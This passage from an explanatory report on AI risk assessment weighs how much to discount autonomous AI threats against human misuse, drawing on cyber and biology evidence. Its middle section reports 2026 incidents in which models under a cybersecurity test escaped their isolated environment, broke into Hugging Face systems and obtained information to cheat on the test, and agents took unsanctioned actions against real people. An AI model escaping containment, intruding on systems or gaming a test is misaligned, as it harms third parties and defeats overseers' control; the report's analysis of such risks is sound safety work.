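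OpenAI initially released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and planned to expand access within weeks. Selective access means early safeguards prevent less beneficial use, because some defenders can use the model while it remains closed to the public. It helps less when the people who would benefit can't easily prove who they are or why they need the model.

The balance also depends on how severe the harm would be. Victims can often recover from a minor computer intrusion, so a somewhat late warning may be tolerable. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For those, the case for using the smallest plausible discount is much stronger.

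### When agents under test reached real systems

Incidents in 2026 raised doubts about large discounts even for AI acting alone. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CSIS reports that the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test, and that other models have since escaped from controlled cyber tests. Also in July, AISI's agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

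Nobody briefed the models in the Hugging Face intrusion on the company's systems, divided up the work for them or checked the pieces. They had to deal with unfamiliar systems and find information themselves. They also found an easier route to a good score than the one the testers intended, so models, as well as people, can choose a less messy pathway. OpenAI says these models did not include Astra, which it later rated Critical.

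An assessor should therefore not assume that messiness will keep an autonomous agent from carrying out a serious intrusion. Anyone who applies a large discount to such threats should have evidence from realistic tests of current models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as making the company's work on monitoring and containment more urgent.

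The incidents don't show that the right discount is zero. They are known successes, and without knowing how often agents tried and failed, an assessor can't calculate a success rate. People had also given the models a goal and computing power. A discount is still easier to justify for an agent trying to survive outside human control than for a single intrusion.

### Whether the distinction is shrinking

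If agents get better at handling messy work without human help, the discount for autonomous threats will fall towards the discount for misuse. In the 40-hour example, if the full discount factor fell from 6.7 to 3 and the residual factor stayed at 1.4, the nine-month gap would shrink to just over four months.

Cybersecurity shows signs of this. In RAND's re-test, agents with little supervision solved challenges that had defeated most people using chatbots. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When someone misusing an AI provides the tools and access, states a goal and then leaves, the AI is working autonomously, so the two discounts should be nearly the same.

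Other evidence is less clear. METR's data showed no narrowing of the gap between messier and cleaner tasks, but they end in May 2025.

The distinction seems more durable in laboratory work. CSIS describes research from 2026 in which AI models generated thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers made and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. The work required experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. An AI without people or equipment could not have done the physical part, however good its designs.

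Assessors could track the change by giving each new generation of models the same messy tasks, with and without an operator. If skilled operators stopped improving the results in a field, assessors could apply the same discount to both misuse and autonomous threats there.
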